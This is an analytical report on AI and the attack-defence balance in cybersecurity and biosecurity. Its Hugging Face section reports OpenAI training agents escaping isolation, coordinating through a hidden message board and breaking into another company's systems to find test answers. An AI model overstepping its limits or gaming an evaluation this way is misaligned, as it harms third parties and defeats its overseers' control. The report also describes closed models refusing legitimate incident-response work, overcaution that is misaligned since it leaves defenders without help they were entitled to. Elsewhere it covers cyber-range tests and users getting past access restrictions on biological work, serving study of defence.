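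These calculations exaggerate the danger for systems that can contain an intruder. If the clinics keep their networks separate, an attack on one need not spread to the others. An epidemic combines all three cases. It may begin wherever precautions are weakest, one successful vaccine may be enough, and the spread of the disease then depends on how many people accept the vaccine. Better AI could transform the search for a vaccine but do very little to strengthen the weakest precautions or increase the number of people who accept the vaccine.

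A platform avoids most of these difficulties because one company decides how much effort to put into defending everyone on it, though the company may still do too little if its users bear the losses.

### Whether the larger party keeps its lead

So far the two sides have improved at a similar pace. Zuckerberg expects the defenders to stay ahead. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examine when such a lead would last. They begin with the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, which fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. It fell because chips do more calculations for each dollar and better methods need fewer calculations to reach the same result.

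When training gets cheaper, more people can afford to train a model that reaches a given standard (the *access effect*), and any given budget buys a better model (the *performance effect*). The performance effect explains how a large company might keep its lead while others gain the abilities its older models had. By the time a small group can afford to match the company's model from three years ago, the same fall in costs has let the company train a better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown add that the largest developers have also increased their spending faster than others and kept many of their methods secret, which widens the gap.

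However, a lead does not always give protection. In their model, a dangerous ability appears once performance passes a threshold, and the access effect eventually lets small groups reach that threshold, however far ahead the leaders are by then. By the time small groups can find flaws in software, the leaders may already have used their better models to find and repair the same flaws, but they may have no comparable defence against a toxic agent.

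The lead can also disappear, because some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful in practice. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spent a hundred times more on the problem today would gain almost nothing. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect does little for them, while the access effect continues to bring others up to the same level. A fraudster's model might reach a ceiling soon. Once it can write a message that looks exactly like one from the victim's bank, improving it further would not help the fraudster, and a better model would not help the bank detect the fraud from the text alone. The bank would have to use another method, such as checking where the money is going.

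Pilz, Heim and Brown think large organisations could keep a substantial advantage by running many more copies of their models, even when model performance is near a ceiling. Zuckerberg relies on the same advantage when both sides have the same model, but that advantage ends once the extra copies have nothing left to check.

A ceiling can suit the defender. If both sides become good enough to find every flaw in a program, the defender does not need a lead, provided that it fixes what it finds. In the illustration with 100 flaws, the attacker is left with none if defenders fix them all and 50 if they fix half. The outcome at the ceiling depends on whether the task favours attack or defence when both sides are equally able, and tasks like making and treating disease may favour the attacker.

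Publishing a model's weights lets others use the model without paying to train one. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore stress the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread, which governments and defenders can use to prepare. But large developers may need a contract or a legal duty before they build defences that bring them no profit. Other defences need permission to operate. Protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages, and a system that responds to intruders automatically needs access to sensitive networks.

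### Technology without a fixed balance

This dependence on permission and incentives leads some critics to reject the idea that technologies favour attack or defence at all. An essay from The Course Correct, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no necessary balance between the two, because so much depends on strategy and politics. The essay accepts that building defences can do some good, but objects to "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that the world can become safe mainly by inventing defensive technologies faster.

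Its main example is an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls against its neighbours. One neighbour secretly has a highly transmissible biological weapon, which it has never used for fear that the disease might spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive measure makes a worse attack more attractive. The example is contrived, and the essay includes a caveat that the problem might vanish if people could still cross the border. A milder version could arise when a bank makes its website very secure. Fraudsters may telephone its customers instead, so the bank's figures for website fraud improve while its customers go on losing money.

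Much of the essay concerns rival states, either of which might strike first. It shows that a country with good defences may still want to attack if attacking is cheaper than defending, and it concludes that "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation". That conclusion applies less well to most AI misuse. A hospital does not consider attacking the criminals who threaten it, and the essay accepts that it makes sense to treat society as the defender against a lone bioterrorist.

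Its point about institutions does apply here. In the model of software flaws, the chance of finding a flaw depends on technology, but the share that defenders fix depends on who has the authority to change a system, who pays for the work and who bears the loss if nobody does it. The same flaw-finding AI can therefore favour defenders in one country and attackers in another. A government that required hospitals to install fixes promptly, and paid for staff to do it, might raise the share fixed from half to 80 per cent. If both sides could find all 100 flaws, the attacker would then have 20 left to use instead of 50, with no change in either side's AI.

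## Software flaws: finding them and installing the fixes

Software falls between the social network and the engineered virus, because the maker of a program can usually write one fix that works for everybody, but on many systems each owner has to install it. In the earlier illustration with 100 flaws, whether better AI on both sides helped defenders depended on the share of found flaws they fixed. AI has become very good at finding flaws, but it is much less clear how far it has raised the share that defenders fix.

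### From discovery to an installed fix

Dealing with a flaw takes five steps: discovery, report, patch, release and installation. Nobody controls discovery, because anyone who can run a program or read its code can look for flaws in it. The finder decides whether to report the flaw. A criminal will keep it secret, and a well-meaning researcher may have trouble working out who still maintains an old program. The maker writes the patch, tests that it breaks nothing else, and chooses when to release it. Attackers and owners both learn from the release that older copies have a flaw, so owners who wait to install the patch are in more danger than before. Whoever runs the software usually controls installation.

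In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program OpenAI runs on its own machines to store software packages. After the agents' activity knocked Artifactory out on 4 July, OpenAI closed the hole and told Artifactory's maker, JFrog. By 28 July, JFrog's notes for a new version listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). JFrog had to write each fix only once, but any other company running its own copy of Artifactory still had to install the new version.

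Installing a fix is trivial for a website and nearly as easy for a browser, since most browsers download their own updates and the user only has to restart. In both cases the maker is a single defender.

A hospital scanner is much harder to update. The hospital owns the machine but cannot rewrite its software. The manufacturer has to check that the changed program still produces correct images, and then the hospital has to find a time when no patient needs the machine. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting that model, the hospital will not get a fix.

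The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security authority, now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC also wants them to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively. That is good advice for a forgotten payroll server, but a hospital that took its only scanner offline would certainly delay patients' care to prevent an attack that might never happen. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of his advice was new and said that the tools to protect the country already exist. If so, the main obstacle is getting thousands of organisations to use them.

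Volunteers maintain many *libraries*, pieces of code that other programmers build into their own products. When a volunteer fixes a library, the maker of each product has to adopt the new version, and then the product's users may have to update as well. Each company that uses the library has a reason to leave the work on it to somebody else, as in Varian's example of companies that share free software.

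AI could make the work harder for volunteer maintainers before it makes it easier. Suppose a maintainer can deal with 5 reports a week and researchers with AI start sending 50. After ten weeks, 450 reports are waiting, and the most dangerous flaw may be anywhere among them. Mistaken reports also take time to check. AI should help a great deal by sorting the reports and drafting patches, but the maintainer still has to decide whether a change is safe for products they have never seen. Paying maintainers might therefore do as much for security as another tool for finding flaws.

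### Finding flaws and repairing them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. The company did not release the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which lets participating technology companies use the model to find and fix the flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*).

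The figure is Anthropic's own, but other evidence makes the general claim credible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw Mythos Preview find and exploit flaws without help in controlled tests. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in working software belonging to two other companies, JFrog and Hugging Face, without being asked to look there.

Evidence about repair is weaker, because we cannot tell from a count of discovered flaws how many have been fixed or how many computers have the fix. Project Glasswing gives the model to companies that can write patches for their own products, so it should speed up every step they control, but it cannot install those patches on the computers of users such as hospitals.

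An unreliable tool is also more useful to attackers than to defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they took about 17,600 actions. Most failed, but the agents could simply try something else. A defender who let an equally unreliable AI change a hospital's live systems could do as much damage as an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that this keeps defenders from fully using AI in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. He also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that offence has the advantage in the short term.

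The argument applies best to repairs on live systems. A defender can let an unreliable model search a copy of the code or read security alerts, because a person can check its findings before anyone acts on them. Defenders can therefore use AI to find flaws about as freely as attackers can, and are most constrained when installing fixes.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practice, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in.

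AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office systems rather than the industrial ones.

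A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had also used shorter tests to estimate how quickly the length of task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time was growing. The previous November, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models did better than the February trend predicted.

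These networks were small and had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems once given access, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many real organisations are weakly defended, so the result was already a concern for them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

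The result, published in December 2026, weakens the argument that models succeed only against networks with no protection. It doesn't show what would happen against a competent security team, because Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no person or AI responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. The computers had no updates from September 2026 onwards, so an organisation that kept its software up to date might have done better. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

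Some differences between Zero Energy and a real company made the simulation easier to defend. Zero Energy had no forgotten machines and no staff who might be tricked. Haigh thought it might be more secure than many live business networks, but he also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The cost matters most where there are many defenders. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could try a thousand clinics for $168,000 and accept failing at most of them. Attempts on real networks might cost more, and the developer of a closed model could notice a customer doing this and withdraw access. Nobody could withdraw access to a downloaded model of the same ability, though AISI has found that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by some months on cyber tasks.

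### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was defending itself. This began in May, when OpenAI was training new research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. They got around both restrictions and used Artifactory as a message board to share what they had discovered.

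OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory because of the outage on 4 July, and the rebuild happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They were working on a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had previously solved, and they started looking for the answers on other companies' systems.

On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day, a Saturday, agents entered Hugging Face's systems through flaws the company did not know about. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they spread across several groups of the company's servers in under 13 hours.

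Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the break-in. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of changes to its published models and software. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

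OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. A security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. That was how OpenAI discovered its own models were the attacker, according to Willison's account of a talk by the company.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says one team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. The outside researchers who reviewed the incident looked only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so the account of the earlier weeks depends heavily on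 OpenAI.

OpenAI should have been an ideal single defender because it owned the machines and could read the agents' reasoning, but one team's knowledge did not reach the team that needed it. OpenAI also had trouble installing fixes. Willison reports that the agents got full control of one of its machines using public attack code for a recently published flaw in the machine's operating system. If OpenAI had not yet installed the fix there, a small company could easily be slower.

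### Why the investigators needed an open model

Hugging Face's investigators began by asking closed AI models to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". They refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker.

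The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack, trace the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

This is good evidence for the wide-access argument. Even if a provider had approved Hugging Face in advance, Hugging Face would have had to send its attacker's data and its own secrets to somebody else. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because its business is built on sharing them. However, it also said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

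Zuckerberg's account of the incident, that open models helped to patch vulnerabilities, goes further than Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis but does not say that the model detected the attack or wrote the fixes.

The case also suggests that defenders do not always need a model as capable as the attacker's. OpenAI wrote in August that open-source models would "soon" have capabilities comparable to its agents', which implies that GLM-5.2 did not. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to analyse the attack because the investigators had the full log. It might not have been good enough to find the flaws beforehand, so the demand for comparable capabilities in the July letter is more persuasive for that work.

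The incident offers less support for restricting open weights, because the attacking models were closed. But OpenAI could stop the tests and lock away the main model's weights once it learned what had happened. If a criminal had been running a downloadable model, Hugging Face could have expelled the attacker, but nobody could have withdrawn the model. Criminals can also avoid the refusals that delayed the investigators by using models with their refusals removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for such versions.

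The July attack was an accident rather than misuse, because no human chose the target. It may understate what a criminal would do with the same models. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical account of the attack said the agent only simulated the destructive commands it tried on the company's cloud systems. An extortionist would have had no reason to be so careful. On the other hand, the agents had enormous computing power and pooled what they learned, and few criminals could afford to run a similar operation.

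### Defenders with fewer engineers

Hugging Face is a poor guide to how a clinic would cope with a similar attack. It employs AI engineers, owns machines that can run a large model, and was already using AI to watch for intruders. It also wrote the software that the agents broke into, so it could fix the flaws for all its users at once. A clinic would have to wait for its supplier to fix them.

Even so, the attack spread over a weekend before Hugging Face dealt with it. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that serious alerts did not reach staff that quickly before. A clinic with one part-time technician cannot do the same without outside help, however good its model is. Below Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small model would help organisations with little hardware,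 and another replied that four compact AI computers could run GLM-5.2. Many companies could afford these, but somebody still has to set them up and know what to look for.

The attack also depended on people outside Hugging Face's control. Hugging Face users had left the 14 credentials exposed. The agents launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had left unsecured, although nobody had broken into Modal's own infrastructure. Both companies could defend their platforms but could not make every customer careful. OpenAI said the agents had got into four accounts on four services, and that it would notify the owners itself. Hugging Face's success in noticing the attack therefore doesn't show how many less capable victims would have noticed.

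The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the weaknesses and their remedies were familiar. Those remedies include giving each program only the access it needs and replacing credentials often. This is encouraging for small organisations, because their cloud providers or software suppliers can build in many of these protections.

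### Software and the conditions for platform defence

Large platforms defend well partly because they meet the five conditions set out earlier. Software meets them unevenly, and the table gives a rough judgement of how well three kinds of software do so.

| Condition | Website | Hospital equipment | Volunteer-run library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender sees most attacks | Usually | No; the hospital and the manufacturer each see a part | No; attacks happen inside other people's products |
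| Central fix | Yes | One patch, but each hospital installs it | One patch, but each product adopts it |
| Attacks recur often enough to learn from | Yes | Seldom at any one hospital | Seldom visible to the maintainer |
| A miss is tolerable | Usually | Not if treatment stops | Depends on which products use it |
| More data and computing power than most attackers | Usually | Manufacturer perhaps, hospital seldom | Seldom |

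Defenders learn less from past attacks on software flaws than from past spam, because once everybody has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers have to find a different one. After OpenAI repaired Artifactory in July, its agents got back in through another flaw within days. Defenders can learn more from how intruders behave once inside, which is how Hugging Face caught the agents.

How tolerable a missed flaw is depends on what the software does. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and carried on, and most companies with good backups could also recover, at some cost. But if the same flaw is in equipment at hundreds of hospitals, or in a software library used across much of the economy, one attacker can do harm in many places before the owners have installed the fix.

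These conditions can change. A manufacturer can design its next scanner to update itself, and a small company can move its records from its own server to a cloud service that somebody else maintains. Each change gives a single defender more of the work, so AI that finds flaws helps the defence much more. But the change also makes that defender a more valuable target. Hugging Face had to check that nobody had tampered with the software it publishes, because if anyone had, customers who trusted its updates would have installed the attacker's code themselves.

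## Biological attack and the slow defences against it

An attack with an engineered virus is the standard example of catastrophic misuse with no single defender. People may spread the virus before they feel ill, and nobody can immunise everyone it might reach.

A biological attack meets almost none of the conditions that help platforms defend themselves. Plots take place in private, and the first patients may look like people with ordinary influenza, so no single party sees most attacks. Attacks are too rare for defenders to learn much from them, and a single missed attack could kill millions. Defenders do have far more money, data and equipment than a small group of attackers, but they need months to turn these advantages into protection. Agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, are a less extreme case because they harm only the people the attacker exposes.

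### Who runs each layer

The earliest layer of defence is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers often order the DNA they need from companies that make it, and a company can check both the sequence and the customer before it ships anything.

Universities, funders and governments run the next layer, laboratory oversight. In July 2026 the White House issued a new policy on high-risk research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, who said that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for reporting on the rest. Such rules work best on people who want to keep their jobs and grants. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that American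 authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident, and that border agents can seize suspicious material but have no standard way to identify it. Official laboratories also make mistakes, and for years the US Defense Department accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and abroad.

Detecting an outbreak takes doctors who see the patients, laboratories that test the samples, and health agencies that compare reports from many places. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that officials notice two weeks late will be about 25 times as large. AI may help with detection. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A rural clinic could use such a tool, but it would still have to test the right patient and tell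 someone who could act on the result.

Deterrence also requires finding out who caused an outbreak, which can be difficult. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and that officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant.

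Unlike medical defences, masks, respirators and air filters can work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet. But governments, hospitals, employers and the owners of millions of buildings must each decide to buy them before an outbreak, and many hospitals ran short of protective equipment in early 2020. A restaurant that installs good filters pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to customers and the people they would otherwise have infected. Each owner therefore has a reason to do too little, as Varian's work on free riding would predict.

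### How fast a vaccine can arrive

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best case so far. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in mid-March. Large trials of the leading vaccines began in the summer, and on 2 December Britain became the first country to authorise one that had completed such a trial. The whole process took just under 11 months, compared with about four years for the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which people often cite as the previous record.

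Money made much of this speed possible. Operation Warp Speed began with almost $10 billion and paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Manufacturers could start delivering as soon as regulators approved a vaccine, but they risked having to throw the doses away if it failed. Scientists also had a head start from years of work on related coronaviruses, which they might not have with an engineered virus.

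Countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths from Covid-19 by the end of 2020, when vaccination had barely begun. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In July 2026, Anthropic published Amodei's description of defence as a multi-year task. Judging by Covid-19, that description fits delivering vaccines better than inventing them.

This timetable limits what better AI can do for the defence. Designing Moderna's vaccine took days, so an AI that designed one instantly would have saved only those days. Most of the 11 months went on trials, manufacturing and approval. AI might shorten some of this by picking better candidates or planning production, but people in a trial would still need time to develop immunity and encounter the disease. AI could be far more valuable against a disease for which scientists do not know how to make a vaccine. CEPI,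 an international funder of vaccine development, wants to have a usable vaccine within 100 days. Reaching that target would depend heavily on factories and trial networks that governments pay for in advance.

### A trial with 153 novices

Attackers need time and skill too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI supplies the skill. It reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, of whom 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory, where they received safety training but no teaching in the techniques. They worked on five separate tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic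 sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry genes, and it causes no known disease.

The trial's main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

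Other results were more favourable to the models. In growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the people with models also reached each of 21 steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with no benefit or even some harm, although the estimated chance of a positive effect was 86 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

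The trial by Hong and colleagues gives little support to the idea that small gains at each stage of a project compound into a large one, at least for novices using these models. If gains compounded, a 1.4-fold gain on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.7. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold effect on completing all three central tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Part of the explanation is that the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice could not easily tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Better models will probably eliminate wrong advice sooner than poor technique.

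The models were from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. AI has improved a great deal since then. The Hindustan Times article describes a study published in *Science* in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. It also reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep that laboratory running, and experts ran both projects, so neither shows what a novice could do today.

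In some ways the participants in the trial had an easier task than an attacker would. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, as they might if someone had downloaded them. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or hide what they were doing. But they could use the models only during sessions and had four hours of training with them, and a determined person might learn to get much more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

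### What developers say about their own models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections against help with biological and other weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, taken because the model's test results had improved. At the time, its safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models. In June 2026, it had published a system card, a document on testing and safety, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. There it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed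 the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

These judgements are compatible with the trial, since a model that often misleads a novice may still help a virologist who can recognise its mistakes. But they come from the company that sells the models and rest largely on tests done at a computer. Hong and colleagues' main lesson is that such tests can overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

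In a risk report, Anthropic lists its protections against the production of known chemical and biological weapons. They include classifiers that check conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, access controls, and security for the model's weights.

### The September 2026 disclosure

Monitoring of this kind led to the September disclosure. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. It described five cases, all involving working scientists who had got round its restrictions on where people may use Claude. It did not claim that any of them intended harm.

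In the first case, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military research institute, would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's investigators found that the requests came through a service with dozens of life scientists among its users, and banned the accounts behind it. The service's developer returned within days and later set the service to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. Such substitute access limits what any one AI developer can achieve by refusing.

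In the second case, a researcher was planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's better models kept this person on its weakest ones for several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mostly clerical.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In one, somebody used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude was allowed to help because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and research on these can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

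Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably determine a user's intentions from a technical question, and that developers should offer advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called each case "an incredibly nuanced situation". The company withheld the names of the laboratories and countries, which protects people who may have done nothing wrong but prevents outsiders from checking its judgement.

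The disclosure is good evidence that skilled people want to use AI for research that could be dangerous. It is much weaker evidence of a coming attack, and Anthropic said the cases did not show an imminent threat from Claude. CBS News observed that the company could find the cases partly because it runs Claude as a closed service.

### Why past attacks mostly failed

Sceptics can point to bioterrorism's long record of failure. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. The list leaves out people whom the police caught before they released anything. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, also "don't scale", so they are poorly suited to killing very large numbers of people. Alexander accepts that a far deadlier attack is possible, but uses the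 record to argue for waiting before restricting open models.

The trial supports the sceptics' view that laboratory work is difficult. Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the central tasks, even though somebody else had built and stocked the laboratory. An attacker who completed them would still need a dangerous pathogen and a way to release it, and would have to avoid infection and arrest. Advice from a model cannot replace materials that nobody will sell, and it is a poor substitute for laboratory experience.

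Even so, the median death toll is a poor guide to the largest attacks. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median is zero but the average is 10,000. A short record of failure cannot rule out a rare success either. If 30 serious attempts have caused no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per attempt could still be nearly 10 per cent, by a standard statistical calculation. The true figure may be far lower, but the record alone is too short to establish that. The record also comes from a period when attackers had no AI to help them.

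Smaller attacks can do a lot of damage too. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. About 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times.

Sceptics who expect the next attack to fail and pessimists who expect most deaths to come from the few attacks that might succeed can both be right. They disagree mainly about how quickly AI will increase the number of people who could carry out one of those few attacks. The trial suggests that by mid-2025 AI had not increased that number much among novices, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared.

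### Screening as a partial single defender

Screening DNA orders is the most developed attempt to make someone responsible for defence before a virus exists. Bostrom's proposal for closely monitored DNA companies would do the same. Screening works whether the customer used an open or a closed AI model.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations began to think about preventing misuse. A company compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the order. Most companies use screening software written by others, so an improvement to one program can protect many suppliers.

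A study in *Science* in October 2025 tested whether screening software could detect proteins of concern that had been redesigned with AI. The redesigned sequences looked different but might still do the same thing. In computer tests, some of them got past the software. The researchers did not show that any of these would be dangerous in reality. They warned the software's makers, who wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, though the improved tools still missed a small share of the designs.

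This biological weakness was handled like a software flaw. Someone found it and told the makers privately, and the makers could repair it for all their customers. The next weakness can be handled the same way only if somebody pays to look for it and suppliers install the update. Screening companies also see very few real attacks, so they have to rely on staged tests, whereas a platform can learn from actual abuse.

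### The law in late 2026

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screened. The standard was due to expand on 13 October 2026 from sequences that resemble known threats to include sequences whose function makes them dangerous. The lawyer Ashwin Ram complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the promised guidance had still not appeared less than two weeks before the deadline.

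On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. People with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and verify their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both the screening tools and the suppliers. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

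This goes some way towards creating a single defender. When NIST adds a sequence to the list, every certified supplier will have to screen orders for it. Federal authorities will also receive reports from many suppliers, each of which sees only its own orders. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

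However, the policy does not bind companies and individuals who use private money, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also warns that a future administration could rewrite the policy and that NIST's work depends on available funding.

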